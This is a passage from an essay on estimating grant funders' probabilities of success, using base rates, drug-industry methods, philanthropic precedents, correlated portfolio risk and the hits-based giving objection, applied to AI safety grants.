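A base rate from funded projects already reflects the reviewers' approval. Suppose 15% of all applicants' projects would succeed, and reviewers are twice as likely to approve a project that would succeed as one that would fail. The success rate among approved projects is then 26%. A funder who raises that 26% because "the panel liked the proposal" counts the approval twice and gets 41%. Approval is new evidence only if it was unusually strong for a funded project, and the NIH data suggest that reviewers can barely tell strong applications apart.

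The same mistake can happen with two opinions that rest on the same facts. A reviewer who reads the proposal and shares the applicants' confidence may simply have believed the proposal, so multiplying 1.65 by 1.65 may count the same evidence twice. It would raise the worked grant's probability to 49%, enough for approval. If the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 among successes and among failures, the combined ratio is 1.95 and the probability is 41%. If the reviewer only repeats what the applicants think, the probability stays at 37%. A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the applicants' forecast adds more information.

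A funder can also count a feature twice, once in the reference class and again in the update. If it calculated the base rate only from teams that had already published a tool, a team's earlier tool is not a reason to raise the estimate. Writing the definition of the class next to each likelihood ratio makes such errors easier to spot.

### How drug companies combine the two views

Drug companies have done the most to combine base rates with evidence about a particular project. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) reports that routine use of a predicted probability of success has grown across the industry. Before GSK adopted this approach, it relied on statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a benefit if the treatment works as well as assumed. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials*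 recounts that GSK designed its Phase 3 trials for 90% power, while industry success rates were lower.

A trial's power can overstate its chance of success because power is calculated on the assumption that the drug works as well as expected. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it does and a 40% chance that it doesn't work at all. A trial with 90% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive then has a 55% chance of success. Grant applicants may overestimate their chance of success in the same way if they assume that their idea is right and estimate only the chance that their experiments will run well.

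In *Improving the assessment of the probability of success*, Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues (2021) describe a method developed at Novartis. They note that companies may start from industry-wide success rates and let the project team adjust them by judgment, which is quick but inconsistent and open to bias. Their method calculates the starting rates from records of 7,956 drug programmes, using features such as the disease and the type of drug. It excludes features that nobody would know when the company has to decide.

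Their example is a Novartis drug for a heart, metabolic or kidney condition. Its Phase 3 trial had started but not reported results, and the team estimated in retrospect its chance of success before the trial. For such a drug, the industry rates were 70% for passing Phase 3 and 88% for approval after that, or 62% for both. The team then considered the drug itself. An earlier trial had measured only a biological marker, while the Phase 3 trial would measure illness and death. Four company experts, three of them from the drug's own team, judged how far an effect on the marker would carry over to illness and death. The table shows the resulting chance of passing each hurdle and all those before it.

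| Hurdle | Chance of passing this and all earlier hurdles |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant benefit on the main outcome | 57% |
| Benefit as large as the company's target, and a favourable trend in deaths | 50% |
| No safety problem serious enough to stop the programme | 48% |
| Approval, and meeting the other targets needed for market access | 38% |

The last step resembles the likelihood-ratio update. Hampson and colleagues asked senior staff how many of 100 hypothetical programmes with various risks would fail after a successful Phase 3, and received 30 usable replies. They used the replies to calculate how much each combination of risks should change the odds of approval. The drug's team rated one risk as medium and the rest as low, which cut the odds from about 7.3:1 to 4:1, lowering the probability of approval from 88% to 80%.

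The 38% is well below the 62% from industry rates, partly because its criterion for success is stricter. A drug can win approval without working well enough for health systems to pay for it. *A New Comprehensive Approach to Assess the Probability of Success* (2022) argues that companies often combine a benchmark for one kind of success with a sales forecast that assumes another, which makes the expected value too high. In this example, that mistake would inflate the expected value by a factor of 1.6.

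Hampson and colleagues also correct for selection. Drugs reach Phase 3 because their earlier results looked good, and some looked good by luck. Those results exaggerate the benefit most when the earlier trial was small and the drug has little real benefit, so one fixed discount for every drug would be wrong. Their prior therefore gives a weight of 23%, in this example, to the possibility that the drug does nothing useful. They chose the weight so that the prior would reproduce the industry's success rate. A grantmaker should be similarly cautious about a promising pilot experiment, because teams whose pilots failed seldom apply.

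The method's developers, mostly Novartis staff, believe from pilot use that it gives more accurate probabilities, but one example can't confirm that. They acknowledge that the industry's record may be irrelevant for very new kinds of treatment and suggest asking experts directly in those cases. AI safety research often has the same problem, and it lacks the thousands of earlier programmes that made the method possible.

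### Precedents in philanthropy

Philanthropic funders have used probabilities of success in their models for years, but they have mostly taken those probabilities from experts. The Hewlett Foundation's *Making Every Dollar Count* (2008) sets out the kind of calculation its staff applied to corruption in Nigeria. The foundation's *Doing good today and better tomorrow* (2009) describes how its environment programme used the approach to plan about $125 million of spending on conservation in western North America.

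The programme surveyed specialists on the benefits, cost and likelihood of success of particular strategies. A second group, with experience of the whole region, then discussed the answers and ranked the strategies. For policy campaigns, staff also used data on voters' preferences. Outside reviewers later persuaded the staff to change some of the likelihoods. This process can catch individual errors, but if all the experts are too hopeful about conservation campaigns, a second round of experts may not notice. The foundation regarded its results as rough approximations and suggested tracking its own grants to improve later estimates. This tracking would gradually supply the missing base rates.

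The developers of a funding model for neglected diseases based their success rates on a large set of past development data and published their assumptions so that others could test them, according to *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*.

Researchers have also tried to forecast the value of a single research project from a reference class. The project developed an online exercise that encourages people to help others. Using only information available before the project began, they predicted the exercise's effect from 30 earlier results and the project's cost from the size of similar grants. They forecast 35 years of well-being per dollar, while their assessment of the finished project gave 7.5. They considered the forecast accurate because both figures were far above their benchmark for the best charities. But an error of almost fivefold would reverse many closer decisions.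 The two estimates also shared some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the forecast's accuracy than it seems.

For AI safety, the closest published precedent is the set of forecasts for 18 proposals described in the first section. They give Transluce, if fully funded, a 31% chance of an outcome much like success in the worked grant. That falls between the 26% and the 37%, but it is only a weak check on the calculation because nobody knows yet whether such forecasts are accurate.

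### Uncertainty shared by a whole portfolio

A funder with many grants may use a Monte Carlo model, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Such models often wrongly treat the uncertainty in each grant as independent. If the funder has overestimated how readily AI developers adopt outside tests, for example, it has probably done so for all its testing grants.

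Suppose the funder makes 20 grants like the one above. It thinks the success rate is about 26% but could be quite different, and describes this with Beta(2.6, 7.4), which carries as much weight as ten cases. If the model draws a new success rate for every grant, high and low draws cancel out. The model should instead draw one rate at the start of each run and use it for all 20 grants.

| | A separate rate for each grant | One rate for all grants |
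|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Chance of at most one success | 2% | 12% |
| Chance of ten or more successes | 2% | 11% |

The average is the same, so a funder who cares only about total expected value can ignore the difference. It matters to a funder who needs at least a few successes to keep its own donors. It also affects how much a funder should learn from early results. If the first ten grants all fail, the estimate for the other ten should fall from 26% to 13%. In a model with separate rates, those failures wouldn't change the estimate.

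In their example, Hampson and colleagues drew one shared value for the drug's effect on the marker in each simulated trial and used it to predict both illness and deaths, so the two results tended to be good or bad together. Correlation between results also affects proposals to reduce risk by funding many projects at once. *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* considers a $30 billion fund for 150 biomedical projects, and its author asks whether anyone could find 150 whose results are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated AI safety projects may be even harder to find, because many projects depend on the same few developers.

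Grants share some risks but not others. The model can draw one shared rate for adoption by developers and a separate rate for each team's delivery. The funder should be able to give a reason for any correlation between grants, such as a common user or a common technical assumption.

A model can also overstate value per dollar when costs are uncertain. Suppose a project is certain to produce $1 million of value and is equally likely to cost $100,000 or $1 million. The value per dollar is either $10 or $1, which averages $5.50. But a funder who supported many such projects would receive only $1.82 per dollar, because most of its money would go to the expensive ones. The model should therefore divide the average value by the average cost, not average the ratios from each run.

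### When yes or no is too crude

A single probability works well when successes are worth roughly the same and failures are worth nothing. It is also practical because past records usually count successes and yes-or-no forecasts are easy to score. If outcomes vary more than that, the funder should give each level of success its own probability and value. The table does this for the worked grant at the base rate.

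| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team delivers nothing | 35% | $0 | $0 |
| The team delivers the test, but nobody uses it | 39% | $100,000 | $39,000 |
| A developer or institute uses it in a limited way | 24% | $1 million | $240,000 |
| It becomes a standard test | 2% | $14 million | $280,000 |
| Total | 100% | | $559,000 |

The average success is still worth $2 million, but half of the grant's expected value comes from a 2% chance that the test becomes a standard. The funder should spend more effort checking the 2% estimate than deciding whether delivery is 60% or 70% likely. The unused test also has some value here because other researchers can learn from it, which brings the total to $1.86 per dollar, slightly more than in the yes-or-no model. A test that gave developers false confidence would need its own row with a negative value.

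Base rates can also cover several levels of success. In the DARPA group, six programmes did not transition, eight produced a product of limited importance, four produced one with widespread or important use, and none dramatically changed a military service. A funder can extend the beta method by adding one imaginary case to each level, which gives 32%, 41%, 23% and 5%. But the 5% comes entirely from the imaginary case, and if the top level is worth a hundred times as much as the others, that case will account for most of the model's expected value. DARPA's longer history is also rough, but it is a better source for the top level and suggests about 3%.

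### The objection from hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky's 2016 case for hits-based giving implies an objection to this whole procedure. He argued that funders should avoid any principle that systematically discourages the largest successes. His examples of such successes include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. He expects the best opportunities to look unusual and to lack strong evidence, so a funder needs staff who know a field deeply enough to recognise a good idea before others do. An average of past grants is weak evidence about such an idea, and a funder who starts from that average may never support one.

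Using a base rate need not exclude long shots, however, because the funder's requirement applies to expected value, not to the probability of success. If the $300,000 grant had a 2% chance of producing $100 million of value, it would return $6.67 per dollar and pass easily, but at 0.2% it would return $0.67 and fail. A funder that backs long shots needs a base rate more than a cautious one does, because intuition can hardly distinguish 2% from 0.2%.

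That rate can't be estimated from Karnofsky's examples, because people remember them for having succeeded. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out.

The objection's point about expert staff is stronger. If they can recognise exceptional projects, their judgment should move the estimate a long way. With an AUC of 0.9, a forecast typical of successes has a likelihood ratio of 5.2 and raises a 2% base rate to 9.5%. With an AUC of 0.55, the estimate stays at 2%. The procedure thus gives expert judgment as much influence as its record supports. But a record of finding rare successes takes a long time to build. If 2% of grants are hits, 100 grants would produce only two on average, far too few to measure anyone's AUC. Until then, a funder can test its staff on more frequent events, such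 as whether outsiders use the work, though skill at predicting those may not carry over to the largest successes.
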